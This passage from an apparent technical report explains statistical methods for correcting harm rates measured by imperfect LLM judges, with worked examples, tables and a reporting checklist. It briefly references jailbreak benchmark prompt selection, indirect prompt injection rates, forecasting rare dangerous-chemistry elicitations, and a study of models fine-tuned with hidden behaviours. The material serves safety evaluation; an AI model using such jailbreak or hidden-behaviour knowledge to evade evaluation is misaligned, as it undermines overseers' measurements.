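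The simulations used 2,000 responses, of which people labelled 20, 100 or 200. PPI++ and the influence-function method gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI. With a judge that was right 60% of the time on each class, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the influence-function method. On real votes between pairs of chatbots, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, and those from the three best methods were 27 to 30 points wide.

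These judges were poor and the simulated rates ran from 10% to 90%, so the results don't carry over to rare harm, but the variance formulas do. The next table applies the formulas to a judge with *f* = 2% and *s* = 94%, with 10,000 judged responses and human labels on a random 1,000 of them.

| Method | 95% interval at a true rate of 0.22% | At a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.0 points | ±1.1 points |
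| PPI | ±0.9 points | ±1.0 points |
| PPI++, influence function or maximum likelihood | ±0.28 points | ±0.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.29 points | ±1.4 points |

At a true rate of 0.22%, PPI++ is much better than Rogan–Gladen, but mainly because it gives the judge very little weight (the best *λ* is about 0.08). At that rate, the 10,000 judged responses help as much as about 84 extra human labels, compared with about 1,460 at a true rate of 5%.

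The judge can't add much to a random sample of human labels because its PPV is only 9%, meaning that most of its flags are false. However many responses it labels, the share of the variance it can remove is roughly *s* × PPV.

The intervals in the table also rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few harmful responses. A random sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful responses about one time in nine. PPI++ would then give an estimate of exactly zero with an interval of zero width. The rule of three is better in that case and gives an upper limit of 0.3%.

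### Which assumption each method needs

PPI and related methods assume that the labelled sample is a random draw from the responses under test. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets, so the sets can have different harm rates. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for using Rogan–Gladen. They simulated a test set with a true accuracy of 50% and varied the accuracy of the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

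Safety evaluators often have this mismatch because they enrich their validation sets with harmful responses. If 20% of the labelled set were harmful in the worked example, the judge would overstate the harm rate there by only 0.4 points, since its misses would offset many of its false flags. PPI would then estimate a harm rate of 1.8%, and PPI++ about 5%, against a true rate of 0.22%. An evaluator who has only an enriched set should use Rogan–Gladen, or weight the labelled responses to match the test set.

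The Rogan–Gladen assumption lets an evaluator label one set and correct the results for every model. It fails when the judge treats the models differently, as Fiedler's exam-question results showed. The table gives each method's estimate of the difference in accuracy between the two models, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Mistral Large was the only judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
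|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one labelled set for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, a labelled set for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, a labelled set for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In both subjects, correction with a shared set was worse than no correction. The correction divides the gap by *J*, which enlarges the part of the gap that comes from the judge's uneven errors. Separate sets removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals too wide to use. PPI++ did best, although its biology interval also did not contain the true value.

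Fiedler advises evaluators to distrust a shared correction if the interval for the difference in *J* between the models excludes zero. This check would have flagged the problem in biology. In mathematics, the shared correction failed even though the interval, −0.25 to 0.02, included zero, so passing the check is only weak evidence that a shared correction works.

PPI++ degrades more gradually as the judge gets worse, because its weight *λ* shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels. Fiedler shows that this protection disappears if PPI++ borrows labels from a different model. *λ* then has to equal 1 / *J* for the estimate to stay unbiased, which makes the method the same as Rogan–Gladen.

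A weighted harm rate has to be corrected with error rates weighted the same way. Pinterest counts views, so a labelling error on a popular post matters more than one on an obscure post. Dobi and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction fully removes the bias if the view-weighted values of *s* and *f* are known. If the labeller makes more mistakes on popular, risky posts, error rates from an unweighted validation set will give the wrong correction.

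### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more from a small number of labels. They use maximum likelihood, which finds the values of *θ*, *s* and *f* that make the observed human and judge labels most probable. With few human labels, it can give implausible error rates, so their method, constrained maximum likelihood, keeps *s* and *f* within bounds.

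The method uses the human-labelled responses to set a range for each error rate. It starts by treating every value as equally likely, updates on the counts, and keeps the central 75% of the resulting distribution. More labels give a narrower range. For example, 20 false flags among 1,000 safe responses restrict *f* to between about 1.6% and 2.6%. The search then moves step by step towards a better fit, and any step that leaves the range is brought back to its edge.

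The estimate is somewhat biased if the true error rate is outside the range. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version in which *s* and *f* are fixed at assumed values, and show that an error in *s* has *θ* / (1 − *θ*) times the effect of the same error in *f*. When harm is rare, errors in *f* therefore matter much more. In the worked example, with 1,000 human labels and 10,000 judged responses, an assumed *f* that is 0.2 points too high lowers the estimate by about 0.1 points by their formula, nearly half of the true rate. An assumed *s* that is ten points too high lowers it by 0.01 points. The bias doesn't shrink as the data grow, so with enough data the unconstrained method is more accurate.

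The constrained method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and the influence-function method on two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. A stratified version groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the Alpaca-7B responses, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Stratifying probably suits harm judges, whose mistakes cluster on certain kinds of response. But a 30% reduction in squared error narrows an interval by only about 16%, and each group needs enough responses labeled harmful and enough labeled safe.

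### Testing whether the harm rate is below a limit

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model's harm rate is below a fixed limit, *α*. It would be a mistake to compare the measured rate with *α* directly, since a model that sits exactly at the limit has a measured rate of *f* + (*s* − *f*)*α*. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, therefore move the pass threshold to that value, and then lower it by a safety margin:

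1. Estimate *s* and *f* from a small set of responses with human labels.
2. Compute the shifted threshold, *f* + (*s* − *f*)*α*.
3. Compute the standard error of the measured rate at that threshold, including the uncertainty in *s* and *f*.
4. Subtract 1.645 standard errors, which limits the chance of passing an unsafe model to about 5%.
5. Pass the model if its measured rate is below the result.

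Suppose the limit in the worked example is 1%. The shifted threshold is 2.92% and the margin is 0.77 points, so the model passes only if the judge flags less than 2.15% of its responses. The judge flagged 2.20%, so the model fails, although its corrected harm rate is 0.22%. If *f* were known exactly, the margin would be 0.28 points, the pass mark would be 2.64%, and the model would pass. With a limit of 0.5%, the pass mark drops to about 1.7%. Since the judge flags 2% of safe responses, even a harmless model would be expected to fail.

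A direct test does much better here. If people labelled 1,000 random responses from this model, it could pass the 1% limit with up to four harmful ones. A model with a true rate of 0.22% would pass about 93% of the time.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge-based test has the better chance of passing a safe model. With unlimited judged responses, *J*² has to exceed

[ *α*² *s*(1 − *s*) / *θ* + (1 − *α*)² *f*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *θ*) ] / [ *θ*(1 − *θ*) ]

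In the worked example, the right-hand side is about 10. *J*² can't be more than 1, so no number of judged responses would help.

Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses. With a good judge, the judge-based test beat the direct one, and tests based on PPI usually did better still. None did as well as a test given the exact values of *s* and *f*. At a limit of 25%, a false positive rate of a few per cent matters little, so the results look much better than in the example above. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. They also say evaluators must choose the judge on separate data, because picking the best of several judges on the labelled set makes its error rates look too low.

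### Multiplying by PPV

The simplest correction is to multiply the measured rate by the judge's PPV, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did for attack success rates. This gives the share of all responses that are both flagged and harmful, which equals *sθ*. It removes the false flags and leaves out every harmful response that the judge missed. Dividing by *s* restores them:

*θ* = *m* × PPV / *s*

The simple version, which only multiplies the measured rate by the judge's PPV, is therefore the special case *s* = 1, and it always gives a rate that is too low if the judge misses anything. For a sensitive judge the difference is small. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard 3 measured 6.3%, and multiplying by its PPV gives 4.3%, close to the true 4.6%. The HarmBench classifier measured 3.2%, which was already too low, and multiplying by its PPV lowers it to 2.6%.

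The PPV also has to come from the test responses, because a PPV from an enriched validation set would be far too high. An evaluator who labels the flagged test responses gets the right PPV and doesn't need to estimate *f*.

### When correction is not worth attempting

Correction adds random error, sometimes more than the bias it removes. When harm is rare and the judge misses little of it, the raw rate is too high by about the false-flag rate *f*. The standard error of the estimated *f* is about √(*f* / *n*(safe)), where *n*(safe) is the number of labelled safe responses. This error is larger than the bias when *f* is below 1 / *n*(safe), which is when the labelled set is expected to contain less than one false flag. For example, if *f* is 0.05% and an evaluator has 1,000 labelled safe responses, the raw rate is about 0.05 points too high, but the correction has a standard error of about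 0.07 points. In such cases, it is better to publish the raw rate with the rule-of-three limit on *f*.

Even when correction beats the raw rate, plain human labelling may beat correction. Lee and colleagues compare the two for a fixed number of labels, with unlimited judged responses. If the judge is right equally often on both classes, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the smaller variance only when the true rate is above a certain level (and below its mirror image near 100%):

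| Judge is right on each class | Correction beats human labels above a true rate of |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 1.04% |
| 99.9% | 0.10% |

When a judge's accuracy is below about 85%, the Rogan–Gladen correction never gives a more precise estimate of the harm rate than the human labels alone. With a more accurate judge, it can do so only if the true harm rate is higher than the judge's own error rate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. At the harm rates in recent system cards, a judge would need a false positive rate of a few tenths of a per cent or less. PPI++, another correction method, avoids most of the loss of precision by relying more on the human labels.

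A measured harm rate is also hard to correct when the judge is very insensitive. The gate on Zhang and colleagues' coffee-ordering chatbot caught about one recurring problem in five. They calculated that a measured rate of 10% from a similar gate would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the gate's exact sensitivity and on specificities that they had to assume. They conclude only that the measured rate is too low by a large and unknown factor.

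If the measured rate falls inside the confidence interval for *f*, as it does in the worked example, the data can't distinguish the model from a harmless one. The correction can still lower the upper limit on the true rate, in this case from about 2.3% (*m* / *s*) to a one-sided 95% limit of about 1.05%. The 1,000 labelled safe responses support a claim that the rate is below about 1%, but not an estimate of 0.22%.

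## Building test sets and labelled samples for rare harm

In the worked example above, 1,000 labelled safe responses were not enough to tell a model with a true harm rate of 0.22% from a harmless one. Nearly all of a well-defended model's responses are safe, so labels spread evenly over them give little information about harm. Evaluators can learn much more from the same number of labels by choosing which responses people read, or which prompts the model answers.

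### Validation sets with added harmful cases

Evaluators need a validation set to measure both the judge's sensitivity and its false positive rate, and each measurement needs different responses. Sensitivity has to be measured on harmful responses, which are scarce. If a model gives a harmful response once in 200, people would have to read about 20,000 responses to find 100 harmful ones. Evaluators therefore collect them elsewhere, for instance from older models or successful jailbreaks. A hundred is enough for a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the judge flags 90 of them, the 95% interval is about 83% to 94%, and when harm is rare, the corrected harm rate changes little across that range.

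The safe responses should come from the model under test, because the judge's false positive rate depends on the mix of safe responses. A random sample of the model's responses works well, since people will label nearly all of them safe.

There should also be many more safe responses than harmful ones, following the earlier rule for dividing labels. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest sizes its validation sets by the number of acceptable posts it needs. Pinterest draws these posts with the same sampling scheme as its daily sample, so the error rates apply to the views it is measuring. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured harm rate.

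Adding harmful cases to a test set changes accuracy, F1 and PPV, so evaluators should report sensitivity and the false positive rate separately or undo the enrichment with weights. In the illustrative validation set at the start, the judge flagged 180 of 200 harmful responses and 8 of 800 safe ones. To represent a test set with a 0.5% harm rate, each harmful response gets a weight of 0.5% / 20% = 0.025 and each safe one a weight of 99.5% / 80% = 1.24. The weighted correct flags total 4.5 and the false ones about 10, so the PPV is 31% instead of 96%. The PPV formula gives the same answer, but weights also work when evaluators have over-represented some kinds of harm more than others, because each kind can have its own weight.

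Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, built a set like this for detecting money laundering. Their source data had 1,015,669 simulated transactions, of which 1,251 (0.12%) were illicit. They kept all the illicit ones, sampled twice as many legitimate ones, and weighted each by the inverse of its chance of selection. The weights made a large difference to the scores:

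| | F1, enriched set | F1, weighted to the full data |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every transaction | 50.0% | 0.246% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, a large language model | 50.6% | 0.251% |

On the enriched set, the language model's score could pass for mediocre. The weighted score shows that it did no better than flagging everything.

The weights also magnify chance errors in the sample. Nitarach and colleagues kept all 363 legitimate transactions that other classifiers had found most suspicious, since these were the most likely false positives. The remaining 2,139 legitimate transactions in the sample represent about 1,014,000, so each counts as roughly 474. A single false flag among them adds about 474 to the estimated number of false flags, while there are only 1,251 illicit transactions to find. The 95% intervals for F1 were 27 to 55 points wide on average, although the estimates were usually within a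 few points of the true value.

Safety evaluators don't have a full list of a model's harmful responses, whereas Nitarach and colleagues knew every illicit transaction in advance because their data were simulated. Harmful responses borrowed from other models may also be too blatant, which would inflate the judge's sensitivity, as described earlier.

### Labelling by verdict

An evaluator who has already run the judge on the test set can use its verdicts to choose which responses people read. In the worked example, the judge flagged 220 of 10,000 responses. People read all 220 and a random 500 of the 9,780 unflagged ones. Suppose they find 20 harmful responses among the flagged ones and none in the unflagged sample.

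The 20 confirmed flags mean the harm rate is at least 0.2%. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the unflagged responses, or about 59, could still be harmful, so the true rate is between 0.2% and about 0.8%. This estimate took 720 labels, fewer than the 1,000 that could not rule out a harmless model, and it doesn't assume that the judge's error rates carry over from another set.

Labelling only the flagged responses gives the judge's PPV (20 / 220, or 9%) but not its sensitivity, because nobody reads the harmful responses that the judge missed. Twenty correct flags among 10,000 responses could come from a judge that caught 20 of 21 harmful responses, which would make the true harm rate 0.21%, or from one that caught 20 of 200, which would make it 2%.

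The upper limit depends almost entirely on how many unflagged responses people read. The table covers the case where none of those responses turns out to be harmful.

| Unflagged responses read | Most harm the judge could have missed | Range for the harm rate | Lowest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,780 responses | 0.2% to 98% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 59 | 0.2% to 0.8% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.2% to 0.5% | 41% |
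| 2,000 | 15 | 0.2% to 0.35% | 58% |

If people do find harm among the unflagged responses, each case counts for many. With 500 labels, one harmful response stands for about 20, so the estimated harm rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. The general formula is

*θ* = *m* × PPV + (1 − *m*) × *q*

where *q* is the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. Leaving out the weights gives a very misleading sensitivity. With 20 harmful responses among the flagged and one among the 500 unflagged, the labelled sample suggests a sensitivity of 20 / 21, or 95%. After weighting it is 20 / 39.6, or 51%.

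The design is also vulnerable to labelling mistakes. If a labeller wrongly calls one safe response in 200 harmful, they will mislabel two or three of the 500 unflagged responses, and the estimated harm rate will rise from 0.2% to about 0.7%. A second person should check every unflagged response labelled harmful, which takes little time because there are so few. Labellers should also see flagged and unflagged responses in a mixed order, without the verdicts. Otherwise they will know which responses the judge flagged, and how common harm seems to them will affect their labels.

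Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied this procedure to a different problem. They trained language models to describe behaviours that fine-tuning had given them, and used other language models to judge the descriptions. To check one of these judges, they sampled up to seven responses for each combination of hidden behaviour, training method and verdict. Four people and two AI models labelled the responses without seeing the verdict or the method. The researchers reported precision and recall for each class instead of accuracy, because accuracy would mostly reflect how they had drawn the sample.

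The labels weakened some of the paper's results. By the judges' verdicts, the older method's rate of made-up descriptions was twice the new one's (59% against 29%). When the researchers reweighted the labels, it was only 1.3 to 1.7 times the new one's. Another judge sorted correct descriptions into broad and narrow ones, and the labellers agreed with only about 30% of its "broad" verdicts. The correction for made-up descriptions is incomplete because it covers only responses that an earlier judge had marked as wrong.

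The design can produce very narrow intervals if a program is accurate enough to read the unflagged sample. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) estimated how many of 5,018,079 police reports of road crashes in Texas mentioned pregnancy. A text search flagged 6,840 reports. A trained model read them all and confirmed 5,333, then read a random sample of 499,306 unflagged reports to estimate how many the search had missed. People checked a sample of the model's verdicts. The corrected count was 5,467 (about 0.11% of all reports), with an interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

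This worked because the model almost never flagged a report wrongly. A false positive rate of 0.01% would have produced about 50 false positives in the unflagged sample, each standing for ten reports, raising the count by about 500. Harm is harder to recognise than a mention of pregnancy, so a harm judge is unlikely to be accurate enough to replace people in reading the unflagged responses.

### Sampling by risk

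A judge's flags divide responses into only two groups, but a classifier can give each response a risk score. Evaluators can then sample higher-scoring responses more often and weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. The classifier's errors don't bias the result, because its scores only determine which responses people label.

Suppose a classifier marks 1,000 of 10,000 responses as risky. The evaluator has people label half of those and one in twenty of the others, 950 responses in total. Each labelled risky response then stands for two responses, and each of the others stands for 20. If the labellers find eight harmful responses among the risky ones and one among the others, the estimate is 8 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 36 harmful responses, or 0.36%. The raw share in the sample, 9 out of 950, is 0.95%.

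Pinterest's system works this way, with the number of views included. A post's sampling weight is

weight = views^*ν* × (score^*γ* + *ε*)

and its chance *p* of being drawn is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts. The exponent *ν* sets how strongly the system favours popular posts, and *γ* how strongly it favours risky ones. The small constant *ε* gives every post some chance of selection, since no weight could make up for a post that the system can never draw. The estimated harm rate is

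sum of (views × label / *p*) ÷ sum of (views / *p*)

over the sampled posts, where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Dividing by *p* cancels the extra chance that the score gave to risky posts. In a chatbot test where every response counts equally, the views drop out.

Over a year of daily runs at Pinterest, sampling by both views and score multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues measured the gain in precision by simulating 300,000 posts, about 0.5% of them violating, and 10,000 labels. With *γ* = 1, violating posts made up 1.9% of the sample instead of 0.5%, and the interval was 46% narrower. Without the scores, evaluators would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get an interval that narrow.

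The next table converts the published results to widths relative to sampling by views alone. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative as the actual sample.

| *γ* | Effective sample size, as a share of the labels | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 8% | about 0.46 |
| 4 | about 1% | about 1.6 |

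At *γ* = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was wider than it would have been without scores. Violating posts with low scores were very unlikely to be drawn, and any that were drawn had weights so large that they dominated the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend testing *γ* = 0 and *γ* = 1 for a few days and then using the smallest value that finds enough violations.

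A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the researchers made the simulated scores much less informative, the interval at *γ* = 1 widened by 63% but was still about 12% narrower than with no scores, and the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate.

These results assume correct labels, and weighting doesn't remove a labeller's false flags. In the example with 950 labels, a labeller with a 2% false positive rate would wrongly flag about ten of the risky responses and nine of the others. After weighting, these count as 10 × 2 + 9 × 20 = 200 responses, which is the 2% floor. Harm is common in the sample but still rare after weighting, so false flags can still make up much of the estimate. Sampling by risk therefore works best when people do the labelling, or when the labeller's false positive rate is already far below the harm rate.

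### Harder prompts

Evaluators can also make harm more common by choosing prompts that the model is less likely to refuse. This makes it much easier to tell two models apart. With a judge that has *f* = 2% and *J* = 0.9, raising the models' harm rates from 1% and 0.5% to 20% and 10% cuts the number of prompts needed per model from about 20,000 to about 250.

Laboratories have moved toward harder tests. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new, more difficult tests of the model's safeguards, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 uses the harder content tests described earlier.

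The harm rate on such a set shows how a model handles prompts that defeated earlier models, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users receive harmful responses. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that card, thezvi argues that typical behaviour matters more for most kinds of content, and welcomes OpenAI's greater attention to real traffic. If evaluators drew hard prompts from real traffic with known sampling probabilities, they could weight the results to estimate the ordinary harm rate, as Pinterest does. They can't do this for a hand-picked set, because nobody knows how often such prompts occur in ordinary use.

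Using a judge to choose the prompts creates another problem, because the chosen prompts may be the ones that provoke false flags. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark began with about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate. Maple and colleagues ran them through 12 systems and selected prompts for each hazard in four steps:

1. Label every response with the benchmark's own judge.
2. Keep the prompts for which the judge marked at least two of the 12 responses unsafe.
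3. Rank these by the number of responses marked safe, and keep the top 75.
4. Have two people choose 24 of the 75, favouring short, clear prompts with an obviously hazardous aim that would be easy to turn into jailbreaks.

Maple and colleagues wanted prompts that could elicit harm but that most systems handled safely, so that a jailbreak had some safe behaviour to undermine. Requiring two unsafe responses also protects against relying on one odd model. But a judge can wrongly flag two safe responses to the same prompt. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and its errors are independent, a prompt that never elicits harm has a 12% chance of at least two flags in 12 responses. With roughly 1,000 prompts per hazard, about 120 such prompts would pass, more than the 75 places available. At a 2% false positive rate, about 23 would pass.

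The ranking makes this worse. It puts prompts with exactly two flags first because they have the most responses marked safe, but their flags are also the most likely to be accidental. The two reviewers chose among the prompts for clarity and adaptability, which would not reveal whether the original flags were right.

The benchmark's results are consistent with some selection of this kind. Every chosen prompt had been flagged for at least two of 12 systems, a rate of 17% or more. On the same plain requests, the benchmark's eight systems had lower rates, 11.08% overall and only 1.56% for violent crimes. The eight systems may be safer than the 12 used for selection, or many of the original flags may have been accidents that did not recur. Reading the responses that were originally flagged would settle the question. Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by having people confirm the flags before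 they select a prompt, or by selecting with one judge and measuring with another that makes different mistakes.

### Forecasting from each prompt's chance of failure

Another way to study rare harm is to estimate each prompt's chance of producing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times in 100 and answers harmfully once has an elicitation probability of 1%. It looks safe in an ordinary test, but a model that answers millions of such prompts will eventually produce a harmful response.

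The method uses the most dangerous prompts in a small test to forecast the most dangerous ones in a large deployment. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that for large *n*, it approximately follows

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *C* and *k* are estimated from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, and the curve is then extended. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The logarithm term then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third for each further factor of ten, the forecast is about 5% for one prompt in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

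Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, but attackers who adapt would violate this assumption. The forecast can vary a lot from one test to another because it uses only ten values.

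In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write a specific harmful sentence or a revealing keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. In a smaller experiment, they sampled responses and counted those that contained the keyword. In separate tests of power-seeking and similar behaviour, they used the probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. These measures avoid a judge's errors because no language model judges the responses, but they capture harm only roughly. Checking for a specific sentence misses every other wording of the same instructions, and a keyword search can count a refusal that names the ingredient.

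Replacing these measures with an ordinary judge would be risky, because the forecast depends on the most extreme prompts, and random false flags can make harmless prompts look extreme. Suppose a model never produces harm, the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses at random, and the evaluator samples 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Most prompts get zero, one or two flags, but the top ten get at least four each, so their elicitation probabilities appear to be 4% or more. The fitted curve would then forecast prompts in deployment that are even more dangerous.

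### Checking the flags a second time

Evaluators can check the judge's flags before counting them, whatever prompts they use. Suppose 50 of 10,000 responses (0.5%) are harmful, and the judge catches 92% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A second judge, the checker, reads only the flagged responses. It also catches 92% of harmful responses, and it wrongly flags 5% of safe ones in general.

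| | Correct flags | False flags | PPV | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 46 | 199 | 19% | 2.45% |
| With a checker whose errors are independent of the judge's | 42 | 10 | 81% | 0.52% |
| With a checker that repeats half of the false flags | 42 | about 100 | 30% | 1.42% |

A checker with a higher false positive rate than the judge can still remove 95% of the judge's false flags if it makes different mistakes. But judges tend to share errors, so evaluators have to measure the overlap by having people label a sample of the flags and counting how many of the false ones the checker also flags.

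A checker can also only remove flags, so it cannot recover the four harmful responses that the judge missed. Here the judge and checker together catch 85% of the harmful responses, down from 92% for the judge alone. The measured rate of 0.52% is close to the true rate partly because the ten remaining false flags happen to offset the eight harmful responses that the judge and checker missed.

People are the best checkers, and reading flags by hand takes the least time when harm is rare. Reading the 245 flags in this example takes about a day at two minutes each. At a measured rate of 0.21%, the figure OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra on indirect prompt injection, there would be only 21 flags in every 10,000 responses.

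One reviewer is not always enough. Dobi and colleagues compared trained reviewers with policy experts on two kinds of content. Using the majority verdict of three reviewers instead of one lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points on the first kind and 1.3 on the second, and caught about 3 points more of the violations. A majority vote of three language models came close to a single reviewer on the second kind. On the first, its false positive rate was 2.7 points lower than the single reviewer's, but the share of violations it caught was 5 points lower.

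Besides the influential flags mentioned earlier, Pinterest's experts study popular posts that keep getting flagged in successive daily samples. If they decide that the policy is unclear, Pinterest clarifies it. If they decide that the post is a new kind of threat, Pinterest passes the case to its enforcement teams. If they decide that the flag is false, Pinterest adds the post to the examples used to improve the labeller.

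The laboratories have published much less about hand review. OpenAI's introduction to the GPT-5.6 content tests describes how it chose the prompts and what the metric checks, but does not state whether people confirmed the flags. The GPT-5.2 card attributes some counted errors to the automated grader, which suggests that someone had examined at least some of the failures. Readers need to know how many, because a published rate of 0.5% could be mostly judge error if nobody reviewed the flags, but is close to a minimum for the true rate if people confirmed every one.

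Reviewing flags for some models but not others can also make a model look safer than its predecessor when it isn't. Suppose two models both have a true harm rate of 0.5%, and the judge flags 2.45% of each one's responses. If people remove the false flags from the newer model's results but not the older model's, the newer model's rate falls to 0.46% while the older model's published rate stays at 2.45%, an apparent 81% reduction in harm.

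### A reporting checklist

Maple and colleagues withheld each system's results for individual hazards because any margin of error they could calculate would have left out the judge's mistakes. Evaluators who publish a low harm rate can give readers most of what they need in a few lines. The entries below describe the worked example with 10,000 responses, and the prompt and labeller details are illustrative.

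| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the prompts came from, and whether a judge's flags helped to choose them | Random sample of ordinary requests, with no selection by a judge |
| Attempts per prompt | One |
| Judge, version, cutoff and definition of harm | Named classifier, default cutoff, written guideline published |
| Flags and responses | 220 of 10,000 (2.2%) |
| Flags that people read, and how many they confirmed | All 220 read, 20 harmful |
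| Unflagged responses that people read, how they were chosen, and how many were harmful | 500 chosen at random, none harmful |
| Who labelled the responses and what they could see | Two people, who could not see the verdicts |
| Judge's error rates on this model | False positive rate 2.0%, sensitivity between 25% and 100% |
| Harm rate, with a range that includes the judge's errors | At least 0.2% and at most about 0.8% |
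| Whether compared models had the same checks | Yes, for both models |
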